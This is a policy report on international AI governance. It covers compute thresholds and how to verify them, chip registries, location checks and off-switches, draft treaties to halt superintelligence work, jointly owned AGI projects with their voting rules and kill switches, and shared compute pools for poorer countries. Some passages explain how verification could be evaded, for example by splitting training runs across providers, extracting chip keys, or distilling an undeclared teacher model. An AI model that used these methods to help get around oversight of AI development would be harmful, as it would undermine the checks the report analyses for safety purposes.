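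Belfield suggests that a registry could start with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. This would leave out Oracle, now one of the five largest American owners of AI compute, and the resellers through whom smugglers buy. He also took smuggling less seriously than any other objection, calling diversion "relatively small and insignificant" on most assessments. Epoch AI's later median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is about thirteen times the order in the example. Export controls can still slow a country down despite smuggling on that scale, but an agency that certifies countries on the basis of where their chips are can't treat it as insignificant.

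**Cloud companies** bill customers for their computing, so they already have records of how many chips a customer used, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the job needed. Software trained on such data has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, and might have exposed the false weather modelling. But nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Customers can also split a job among several providers. One analysis that Ansari cites shows how a customer could pass off a training run of 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP as 58 separate runs of 10^22. Companies that own their chips have no cloud provider to report on them.

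Inspectors can visit a data centre, compare the chips with the registry and look for signs of tampering. This needs no new technology, but it takes a lot of people, and inspectors learn little from a visit about how the chips are used afterwards.

Mechanisms on the chip could fill that gap. The simplest one checks the chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes at most four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up and running such a system would cost under $1 million over several years. The system would help find the 5,000 diverted chips, unless someone had extracted their secret keys and put the keys in a computer near the server.

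Measuring what a chip does is harder. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and whoever controls the chip's firmware can access them. Researchers have also proposed that developers save snapshots of a model's weights during training, so that inspectors can later rerun short segments of the training and check whether the results match. These methods are still at an early stage. Nvidia's existing security features can verify some things about the work of a single GPU, but as of Ansari's review they did not cover jobs spread over many GPUs, which include all frontier training.

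An off-switch in the chips would let a suspension take effect in days. Each chip would need a new digital licence every so often, and without one it would slow down drastically or stop. But whoever issues the licences could also shut down another country's hospitals and banks if they ran on those chips, and few governments would accept the United States having that power. Some designers would require a majority of a group of governments to approve each licence, though Ansari found no detailed design for sharing the power to switch chips off.

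Any mechanism on a chip also has to withstand tampering by an owner with physical access to it. A well-equipped state laboratory could probably defeat the protection on individual chips, but doing this to thousands of them one by one would cost too much. Ansari therefore argues for chips that show evidence of tampering, much as a broken seal does at a nuclear site. That seems a reasonable standard for large clusters, but it wouldn't catch a back door that a state had inserted at the factory into every chip of a production run.

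Ansari's main finding is that a treaty between distrustful states most needs the mechanisms that are furthest from ready. Of the six mechanisms Ansari considers central to verifying a treaty, inspectors could use only physical inspection and parts of supply-chain monitoring today. Chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the rest, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work started in 2026, the mechanisms would be ready between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari thinks the concentration of chip manufacturing, which makes it possible to require such features, could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one.

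These grades and dates come from one author's reading of published work, not from a panel of experts, and secret work may be further along. The order of readiness is more believable than the exact years. That order suggests that an agency founded soon would have to rely on paperwork, power meters and human inspectors.

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability is falling, and better meters wouldn't solve that problem. A developer can also train a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel should regularly lower the threshold. For instance, when a model matches an earlier one on a broad set of tests with a third of the compute, the panel could cut the threshold to a third of its previous level. The rule would then keep covering roughly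 the same abilities, but each cut would bring in more developers, and an agency that began with ten companies to watch could end up with universities on its list as well.

### What nuclear inspectors can and cannot do

The IAEA is the usual model for such an agency. Its inspectors monitor more than 700 declared facilities and check countries' records of nuclear material against what the facilities hold. They also interview staff, install remote surveillance, take environmental samples that can reveal undeclared work, and use satellite images. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) supports these inspections by forbidding its members to export nuclear material to states without IAEA safeguards. Belfield's chip agreement copies this link between exports and safeguards.

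IAEA inspectors work with the consent of the states they inspect. They cannot seize material, punish a government or switch off a reactor. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and North Korea left it and built them too. Still, there are probably fewer nuclear states than there would have been without the treaty and its inspections. The IAEA dates from 1957, but its members agreed on the model for its inspections only in the early 1970s.

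Chips are easier to control than nuclear material in that fewer companies are involved in producing them. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each kind of sensitive nuclear equipment, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. AI is harder to control in other ways. Chips aren't radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders can't find them. Stealing a bomb's worth of uranium leaves a shortfall in the store, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place.

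The biggest difference between inspecting nuclear material and inspecting chips may be that counting chips doesn't show how they were used. Nuclear inspectors look for missing material, but every chip in the example's data centre could have been in its rack, with the right serial number, throughout the illegal training run. An agency for AI has to know what the chips were computing, and the owner has commercial and sometimes military reasons to keep that secret. A government could also learn a lot about its own citizens and companies from records detailed enough to show what the chips computed.

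### A cartel of chip producers, or no agency at all

The United States nearly ran an allocation scheme on its own. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the Diffusion rule), which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy advanced chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes were still barred from buying them. Most other countries were each capped at roughly 50,000 advanced GPUs through 2027, with exceptions for approved companies, and a government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule. It said the rule burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by placing them in the middle group.

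The Diffusion rule shows that a chip-exporting government can write quotas by country and attach conditions to them. The caps never took effect, so the rule gives no evidence on whether they would have worked. The policy was reversed within four months, after a change of president, which shows how little security a country has when another government sets its quota.

Belfield's agreement would replace the judgement of one government with published standards that any country could meet. Critics could still call it a cartel, because the states that make the chips would decide who gets them. Belfield concedes that people have attacked the NPT for similarly dividing countries into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might resent losing access. He replies that export controls exist anyway, and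 that certification at least offers countries they shut out, such as China, a way to regain access.

That answer is fair for a country that can't buy chips now, but one that can would only lose by the change unless membership brought something else, such as help with testing or a vote on the standards. Importing states will probably want both, and some protection if the agency misuses its powers.

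The plan also has to work if a great power refuses to join. Belfield expects China to stay out, because it objects to the export controls and because the United States and its allies would fear espionage. Chinese developers could then ignore the agency's standards while everyone else bore the cost of meeting them. This might be tolerable for a few years, since China makes few advanced chips. Developers in certified countries would still complain, with some justification, that caution was making them lose their lead.

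American refusal would be worse, and the White House's science adviser has already rejected any move towards global governance of AI. The other producers could put pressure on Washington by holding back their part of the supply chain, but Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence and are unlikely to do so. Members can therefore use the agreement to discipline countries that import chips, but it can only start if the United States decides that it serves American interests.

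### A treaty to stop work towards superintelligence

Belfield wants frontier AI development to continue under supervision, but researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, want it to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains their draft treaty. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The researchers believe that nobody knows how to make such a system share human aims, and that building it too early could lead to human extinction.

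The draft sorts training runs by size:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

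The 50,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would reach the prohibited level in about 14 hours. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that level. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much.

Scher and colleagues would put every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility to make the limits enforceable. Smaller groups could stay outside these facilities because even 16 H100s at 40 percent utilisation would need about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. Governments would have 120 days to find and register their larger clusters, and would then need approval to move chips. The draft covers old chips as well as new ones because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total.

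The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council. Each could veto the decisions of a technical body that keeps the registers and proposes changes to the limits. States that stayed out would get no AI chips and could face sanctions, and if they tried to build superintelligence, members could disrupt the attempt. Taiwan is a difficulty because it makes most of the chips and China claims it. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it already accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. The researchers propose something similar.

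The draft also restricts research, which is probably its most contentious part. The researchers cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years one H100 could do what 27 do now, well over the draft's limit of 16, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI more capable or would undermine verification. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The researchers think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which makes this more practical than it sounds. Tracking scientists for what they might discover is still a serious intrusion, however.

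They admit serious drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, possibly for decades, and the United States would give up its lead. Industry and financial markets would lose money, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse the controls. They argue that the present course carries a worse risk of abuse, because whoever built an obedient superintelligence might gain power that nobody could challenge.

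Whether these drawbacks are justified depends largely on how likely catastrophe is. The researchers say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and that no government would accept such a risk from a nuclear plant. But the AI figure summarises opinions, whereas engineers can base much of a nuclear estimate on tests and operating records. Someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times smaller, or that a shorter pause would be enough, could reasonably reject the draft. Belfield's agency will seem too permissive to anyone who accepts the 10 percent figure, because it would let developers continue frontier training after passing tests that may miss the danger.

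Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. Even if it did, the treaty's first months would be awkward, because China would have to register smuggled chips and the United States would have to let Chinese inspectors into its largest data centres. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with steps that build confidence and make each side's work more visible to the other. The agreement between Washington and Beijing to talk about AI incidents is a small step of that kind.

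## AI projects owned jointly by many countries

Some researchers want countries to own frontier AI projects jointly instead of regulating projects that belong to someone else. An owner can read the logs of a training run and order the staff to stop, whereas an inspector can learn only what the developer, the law and the hardware allow. Most of these researchers are thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do for a living.

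Their proposals differ in who pays, who decides and who may use the resulting models.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who decides | Who may use the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational AGI Consortium, with a monopoly on dangerous work | Member states | Member states, by rules still to be written | All members share the benefits, but only vetted researchers work on the models |
| Partnership of "bridge powers" | Members, in money, chips, data or staff | Appointed managers whom the members oversee | Members, probably under licence |
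| US-led allied partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | The US government, after consulting the others | The United States first, then its allies |
| Open Global Investment | Anyone who buys shares in an AI company | Shareholders, within the host country's laws | Customers, on the company's terms |

The two partnerships are both coalitions that would compete with other developers. They differ mainly in whether the United States belongs.

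### A monopoly on dangerous work

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train the most powerful models. It suggests a limit of 10^24 FLOP for everyone else, the same level above which Scher and colleagues' later draft treaty would ban most training. Member states would order cloud companies to refuse larger jobs. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) adds a lower limit, above which a company could train a model only after convincing a regulator that the risks were acceptable. Projects below the lower limit would continue as before.

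Hausenloy and colleagues want a monopoly because tests on a finished model may come too late. A model could gain dangerous abilities during training, and a company with competitors close behind has a reason not to pause and check for them. MAGIC could pause because it would have no competitors. Its researchers would begin with models about as capable as existing ones, look for designs they could prove safe, and build more capable models only if they succeeded. The consortium would first release narrow scientific tools, such as ones for finding medicines. Such discoveries cost almost nothing to share, so every member could have them.

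Nobody yet knows how to prove that a powerful model is safe. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence for the safer designs they have in mind, and that one laboratory might make slower progress than many independent ones. As a compromise, they would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though it would be less secure than a single one.

Many countries would join the ban, but only a small group would see the research. Scientists would face prison for leaking secrets and could not do similar work after leaving. Miotti also proposes that governments practise emergency shutdowns, for instance by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

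The proposal has no formula for votes or contributions, and Hausenloy and colleagues leave its political feasibility aside. The missing voting rules matter more because the consortium would be a legal monopoly, so a country that disliked its decisions couldn't move its money to a competitor.

### A coalition without the United States

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a multinational competitor to American and Chinese AI developers. It is addressed to "bridge powers", countries that have researchers, data and some compute but too little to keep up with the frontier alone. If these countries rely on American or Chinese AI, the supplier can copy their data, raise its prices or cut them off. If they do without it, their economies and armed forces may fall behind. Models that anyone can download help for now, but they trail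 the best closed models, and governments may ban their release once they become dangerous enough.

The case for pooling depends on the difference between training and inference costs. A training run costs the same whether one country uses the model or fifteen do, while inference costs grow with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own inference.

Europe already has some of the hardware. Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany, has 24,000 GPUs, and the European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If those 500,000 chips were as fast as H100s and worked together at 40 percent utilisation, they could perform about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. That is 25 times what the 20,000-chip cluster in this report's first example could do. But the chips would be split among five sites, which would slow training. Belfield cites an experiment in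 which a small model took about twice as long to train across several sites.

The leading companies have much more computing power. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Google DeepMind alone was using nearly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Europe's new chips will probably be faster than H100s, but Google is buying faster chips too.

Abecassis and colleagues project from past trends that the leading cluster will cost $5.7 billion to build in 2026, $10.8 billion in 2027 and $20.6 billion in 2028. They warn that these figures are uncertain and aren't annual budgets, since a laboratory may build several clusters and run many experiments. The EU has committed more than €20 billion, which would roughly pay for the leading cluster of 2028 but not for both that and the 2027 cluster.

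Four American companies planned to spend far more in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At that rate, they would spend the projected price of the 2028 cluster in about ten days. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the companies' money also pays for inference and ordinary cloud services. Abecassis and colleagues don't propose to match that spending. They point to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. A coalition could plausibly train one very good model with the resources Abecassis and colleagues list. There is much less evidence that it could keep up year after year, which they concede would probably take far more investment.

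They are more optimistic about attracting researchers. In October 2025 they looked up the 100 most-cited researchers whose Google Scholar profiles carry the label "machine learning" and found that 87 either worked outside the United States and China or came from other countries. They conclude that bridge powers might "call home" a large proportion of leading researchers, perhaps a majority.

The count alone can't support that conclusion. It combines people who left India or France long ago and have well-paid jobs in California with people who already work in Toronto or Paris. Citation counts also favor older papers, while a frontier project needs engineers who have recently built very large models. The count does show that many leading researchers have ties to countries that could try to recruit them.

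The coalition would also need American-designed chips, and the plan assumes it could keep buying them. It would depend less on American models, but the US government could still block its next computing cluster by refusing an export licence. Abecassis and colleagues argue that even a project that fell short of the frontier would give its members trained staff, useful data and more influence in negotiations. That seems right, though cheaper projects might provide some of the same benefits.

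### An American project with paying allies

The fourth institution Belfield proposes is a project led by the United States. The United States, its allies and private funders would pay for a very large computing cluster on American soil, and American security agencies would protect it. Companies would already have ordered the current generation of chips, so the project would commit to buying the next one. It would train one frontier model as a pilot and build a bigger cluster only if the pilot went well.

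He compares the project to the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with Lockheed Martin and several allies. An ally's tier in the programme reflected how much it paid, how much technology it received and how soon it got access. The programme became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

People in partner countries could use the finished model over the internet. Alternatively, licensed companies or agencies in each country could hold copies and adapt them to local needs, under monitoring similar to that for nuclear reactor fuel.

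Belfield expects the US government to consult its allies but make the decisions itself, because under most voting systems it could face deadlock or be outvoted. Allies could threaten to leave, and this threat would be strongest at the start, while the project still needed their money, Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chips. Once the cluster was running on American soil, an ally that withdrew would leave its investment behind. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States denied them access to the atomic bomb after the war.

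Belfield uses his own judgement to rank an allied project against a private one and a purely American one on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. One of his better arguments is that a president could secretly order a national project to use powerful AI in a surprise attack on China, but would find it harder to hide the plan from several allied governments and companies. This would reassure China only if the allies knew what was happening inside the project, which a right to be consulted doesn't guarantee.

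### Buying into the companies

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving development to one or more companies and letting individuals, pension funds and governments around the world buy shares, including the host country's rivals. He suggests that any single country's holding might be limited to 20 percent. The host, probably the United States, would still set safety rules and could block a dangerous product. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell.

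Bostrom considers international shareholding in AI developers practical because it is close to what already exists and relies on property law, which may hold up better under pressure than a new institution. It also gives rivals a financial stake. If a Chinese fund owned a large share of an American developer, China would profit from the developer's success and might be less inclined to race against it.

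However, a share of the profits does not necessarily bring control. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares have one vote each, while shares in two restricted classes have 10 and 1,000 votes each. A company might sell a million ordinary shares around the world and give its founders 10,000 shares with 1,000 votes each. If every share earned the same profit, the founders would receive 1 percent of the profits and have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom would like votes to be spread widely too, but a company could adopt his model without spreading them.

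He argues that open investment would still be fairer than an American state project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because about 96 percent of the world's people would have nothing. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and his estimate for shares leaves out the extra votes that some shares carry. People without savings would depend on a charity or a national wealth fund to buy shares for them.

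Foreign shareholders would also have to trust the host government's promises. The US government withdrew the Diffusion rule four months after issuing it, and it would face far more pressure to break a promise about a company whose product might decide a war. Bostrom suggests placing some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them as a last resort.

### What Intelsat's members paid and received

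The United States has shared control of an important technology before, through the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), which built and ran a global network of communications satellites. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar recommend Intelsat as one model for a joint AGI project.

Intelsat's members invested capital and paid for the service they used. In return, they received a share of the profits and free access to technical information, and their companies received contracts if their price and quality were competitive. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system.

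Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system. The United States made the most international telephone calls, and long domestic calls to places such as Hawaii also counted, so in 1964 it began with 60.1 percent of the votes. The rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 percent, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so the United States needed some European support. If members still disagreed after 60 days, an additional 8.5 percent was enough for some of these decisions, including those on budgets and launches, so the Europeans could not block them forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

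In exchange for its early dominance of Intelsat, the United States had to promise to renegotiate. The agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its share at 40 percent, however much it used the system, and required COMSAT to hand over management by 1979. The early choices had long been made by then. Intelsat had reached every continent in 1969, using the kind of satellite Washington preferred.

An AGI project might not follow the same course. In 1964 all sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could count on a stronger position later. A successful AGI project could increase the lead of whoever controlled it, and a promise to renegotiate would then be worth much less. Armed forces also had separate satellite systems, while the same AI model might do both civilian and military work. But Forethought points out that the United States depends on allies for chips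 far more than it depended on them for satellite technology. These allies could therefore ask for better terms at the start.

Researchers also often compare a joint AI project to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Like AI clusters, particle accelerators became too expensive for small countries to build alone. CERN's member states pay roughly in proportion to the size of their economies, but each has one vote, and they could decide on each larger machine separately. Belfield thinks the comparison fails because CERN's physics has little military use. Rival states can share a particle accelerator without much fear that one of them will use the results against the others.

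### From voting shares to control of a model

Suppose four countries own a frontier project and hold 40, 25, 20 and 15 percent of the votes. A proposal passes if the votes in favour reach a set threshold.

| Members in favour | Combined votes | At a 60 percent threshold | At a 65 percent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 + 25 | 65 | Passes | Passes |
| 40 + 20 | 60 | Passes | Fails |
| 40 + 15 | 55 | Fails | Fails |
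| 25 + 20 + 15 | 60 | Passes | Fails |

If a proposal needs at least 60 percent of the votes, no country can block it alone, because the three members other than the largest have exactly 60 percent between them. If it needs 65 percent, those three fall short, so the largest member has a veto. In general, a country can block a decision alone if its share is greater than 100 percent minus the threshold. The largest member would also have a veto if the rule required *more than* 60 percent.

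The effect of a veto over a frontier model depends on what happens when a vote fails. If members must vote to release the model, the largest member can use its veto to block the release. If the model runs until members vote to stop it, the same country can keep it running even after the others conclude that it is dangerous. To prevent the second situation, members could require a new vote before each stage of training, so that a deadlock would stop the work.

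MacAskill's later proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), would give the United States 52 percent of the shares. Eight other founding members, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would together hold 15 percent. Ten percent would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models, and other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Deploying a model, releasing its weights or changing its basic aims would require two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders.

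The two-thirds vote may restrain the United States less than it seems. Only countries could vote, so shares bought by companies would carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the rules counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, just over two thirds. The requirement that six of the nine founders agree would then be the only real check on American power over the most important decisions.

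Voting rights also give members little control if one of them can ignore the result. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States, which could take them over once they had produced AGI. Forethought therefore proposes kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

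Forethought adds that the encryption might not be technically feasible. A model has to be loaded onto chips to run, so the encryption would have to protect it even from the government that controls the building where the chips are housed. The switches could also be misused. If one leader could use them alone, a founding country in a trade dispute could threaten to shut down a service that all the others relied on.

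### Racing, capture, delay and theft

A coalition's project might make the AI race worse. American and Chinese developers would have another rival, and governments that had spent billions would want results. Abecassis and colleagues reply that their partnership wouldn't have to seek short-term profit or market share, and that its commitment to responsible development would attract researchers and push competitors to behave better. But they also hope to "track or even surpass the AI frontier", and a project with that goal will be hard to slow down when its rivals don't.

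Belfield expects an allied project to have such a lead in chips and talent that it could take its time over safety. To secure that lead, governments might eventually have to sell the best chips only to the project and bring the remaining private developers into it. China would also have to accept being behind. MAGIC avoids adding a competitor only if its worldwide ban holds.

Reducing the number of projects makes each one more tempting to seize. A faction that seized the only project would face no rival with comparable AI. Forethought hopes a coalition of democracies would reduce this danger, since each government would fear the others and insist on checks. That is plausible when the members write the treaty, but governments change, and checks between governments might not protect citizens if all the members wanted to use the system against their own people.

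One version of Bostrom's model has several companies, which would limit what any one of them could do. But if one refused to sell a harmful product, another could sell it instead.

Joint ownership can also be slow. Intelsat's founders signed their agreement two years after the American law that prepared for it, which was quick for a treaty, but a frontier model can become outdated in less time. Abecassis and colleagues attribute some of the trouble in earlier international projects to long searches for consensus. They would let appointed managers run the project and limit governments to oversight. That makes sense for buying chips or hiring staff. Delay does less harm in deciding whether to release a model that might be dangerous, so governments could keep that decision.

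More member countries also mean more people who could steal the model. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that large projects can be kept secret, and cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. It is an odd example because the Soviet Union found out about the project even though the public didn't, partly through Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship.

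Belfield hopes that state protection would make a joint project more secure than a company. When he wrote in 2024, no AI company could reliably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone a foreign intelligence service. But strict security means intrusive background checks, travel limits, and work in windowless rooms without personal phones, which would put off recruits. Many government facilities also admit only citizens without close family in rival states. The same rule at a joint project would exclude some of the foreign-born researchers whom Abecassis and colleagues hope to bring home.

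## Sharing computing power among countries

Countries with money, chips or researchers to offer can gain a stake in a joint project. Most countries have little of these, and they mainly want computing power for more ordinary work than building a frontier model, such as adapting a medical model to local patients or running a translation service for a ministry.

About a fifth of the world's people live in Africa, but less than 1 percent of data-centre facilities are there, according to Boyd Chislett of Cassava Technologies, an African network and data-centre company, quoted in ITWeb. Richer developing countries are short of compute too. Brazil has 1 percent of the world's data centres but only 0.2 percent of the world's computing power, Fabro Steibel of the Brazilian institute ITS Rio told a conference session recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance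 for AI* (2025).

Some campaigners think rich countries owe poor ones a share of computing power. In the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), two networks of groups from the global South argue that the South supplies AI with minerals, land, water and badly paid labour but has no say in it. They want investment in "global public compute" and a rule borrowed from climate agreements, under which richer countries carry more of the burden. They also say that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90 percent of AI data-centre capacity. Epoch AI's estimates suggest a lower share, about 76 percent for the five largest American owners and all Chinese companies combined, but that would hardly weaken the networks' complaint.

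### What countries can share and who can take it back

A country can receive help in several forms, and they differ most in how easily somebody else can end them.

| What the country receives | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|
| Chips on its own soil | The chips' owner or the power company; exporting states can refuse replacements but cannot recall the chips |
| Time in a regional pool of chips | The host government, or the members by vote |
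| Cloud credits (prepaid time on a company's machines) | The cloud company or its home government, almost at once |
| Access to a finished model over the internet | The developer, its home government, or the platform that carries the service |
| Money | The donor or lender, until it has paid |

Access to finished models is the quickest to arrange. Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI told Steibel's session that companies could reach people with poor connections by building AI into widely used services such as WhatsApp. This would bring OpenAI customers and also benefit people who would otherwise wait years for a data centre. But either OpenAI or WhatsApp's owner, Meta, could end the service.

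Once a country has downloaded a model's weights, nobody can take the model away, but the country still needs computers to run it. In the United Nations University report *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out that openly licensed systems can stay out of reach for lack of data, computing power and expertise. They recommend a plan for public-interest access to computing power that covers adapting and running models as well as developing them.

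Buyers sometimes want to be able to shut off an AI system themselves. The Berliner Zeitung reports that Barbados's Mia Mottley wants an emergency cut-off to be a condition of purchase. A government whose hospitals depend on a foreign model also needs a promise that the supplier won't switch it off during a trade dispute.

The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), by Secretary-General Guterres, sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". In the lowest two tiers, which cover the poorest countries, investors can't expect returns that justify the risk, so the report suggests a small amount of local computing power, with cloud services for the rest. Taxes, aid or philanthropy would pay for it.

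### How a regional pool would work

Participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed regional pools that would give countries a basic level of computing power, with support from governments, businesses and philanthropies, Xinhua reports. The African Export-Import Bank is discussing a similar idea, in which neighbouring countries share a data centre instead of each building an expensive one, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). The Bridgetown pools are still only a proposal. To see what the countries would have to settle, suppose ten neighbours want to share 5,000 GPUs.

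They first need money. An H100 costs roughly $31,000 at 2025 prices, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. If the building, network, cooling, staff and five years of electricity double this to $62,500, the pool would cost about $310 million. Most of the ten couldn't justify spending that much, so donors would have to pay for much of it.

Steibel suggests organising the purchase like Gavi, the alliance through which countries and foundations have bought vaccines together since 2000. One group would raise the money and account for it, another would decide what to buy, and a third would decide how to share it. If the groups were independent, a chip company that donated to the pool could not also choose the chips.

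The members must then agree on a site with a steady power supply and good internet cables. The other nine must trust the host government, because its police could enter the building and its ministers could order the operator to disconnect another member. A treaty could forbid this, and splitting the pool between two countries would limit the damage if one of them broke the treaty.

Chislett says that 40,000 GPUs need over 100 megawatts, or more than 2.5 kilowatts each. At that rate, the pool would need more than 12.5 megawatts. If electricity cost ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the pool would use about $11 million worth a year, while the chips alone would cost about $31 million a year if they lasted five years. An unreliable grid that cut power a fifth of the time would waste about $6 million worth of chip time a year.

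Someone also has to decide who uses the chips and when. With a tenth of the time set aside for repairs, the pool could offer about 39 million GPU-hours a year. The members might divide half of this equally and award the rest to the best projects from any of the ten countries. Each country's guaranteed share would be about 2 million GPU-hours, as much as it would get from running 225 GPUs day and night. The main technical argument for pooling is flexibility, since a country could instead use its share to run 2,000 GPUs at once for about six weeks, which it couldn't do with 225 of its own.

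The half shared equally protects small countries. If all the computing power were awarded on merit, universities that already had experienced researchers would probably win most of it, and the countries that most needed practice would get little.

Security is harder in a shared building than in a national one. The operator would have to keep each member's patient records hidden from the other nine and from the host, and guard any valuable models against theft. Members could do their most sensitive work at home, which is another reason to have a few local machines.

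The pool would have to replace its chips after about five years. Donors often prefer opening a new building to paying its running costs, so a pool that depended on a single round of gifts could be left with outdated chips. The members would need a replacement fund from the start, perhaps financed by charging companies for spare computing time. They would also need export licences for the new chips.

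### What $3 billion would buy

Guterres's proposed Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building could pay for such pools. In 2025 he suggested an initial target of $1 billion to $3 billion, which would help a group of countries move out of the lowest tier within two to four years, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. By February 2026 the target was $3 billion, which he described in a New Delhi speech published by the United Nations as less than 1 percent of one technology company's annual revenue. The Bridgetown declaration again sought about $3 billion in first pledges but named no donors, according to the Berliner Zeitung.

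At the assumed cost of $62,500 per chip, $3 billion would pay for 48,000 H100s. They would need over 120 megawatts at Chislett's rate and amount to about 0.3 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But the fund is also meant to pay for skills, data and national strategies. If half the money went to computing power, it would buy 24,000 chips, enough for nearly five pools like the one above.

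The whole fund equals about 0.4 percent of the roughly $725 billion that the four big American companies planned to spend in 2026, or a day and a half of their planned spending. That is small for the industry but would still be useful to a country with almost no computing power.

The comparison also shows that Steibel's model fails on bargaining power. He says Gavi buys more than a third of the vaccines sold worldwide each year, and a customer of that size can negotiate prices. A fund that spent $3 billion over several years would be a minor customer for Nvidia, which could sell the same chips to Microsoft. Lau-Schindewolf said at the session that "everyone needs more" compute. Buying together would still help small countries, which would otherwise each negotiate alone for a few hundred chips, but it probably wouldn't lower the price much.

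Governments and charities would provide the core of the fund, with development banks as partners. Digital Watch also lists other ideas, including a voluntary contribution by large technology platforms of between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of certain transactions. To raise $3 billion, the platforms would have to contribute on $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, or $30 trillion at the lower rate. Lenders could also forgive part of a country's debt if it spent the money on AI capacity, or investors could buy bonds that donors would repay later. These ideas might bring the money sooner, but they would still require wealthy donors, lenders or companies to agree to pay.

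Donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would sit on the fund's steering committee, and independent panels would assess each project. The fund would pay grants as countries achieved results agreed in advance. This would protect donors from paying for empty buildings, but it could leave out the weakest governments, which may need the money before they can show results.

### What already exists

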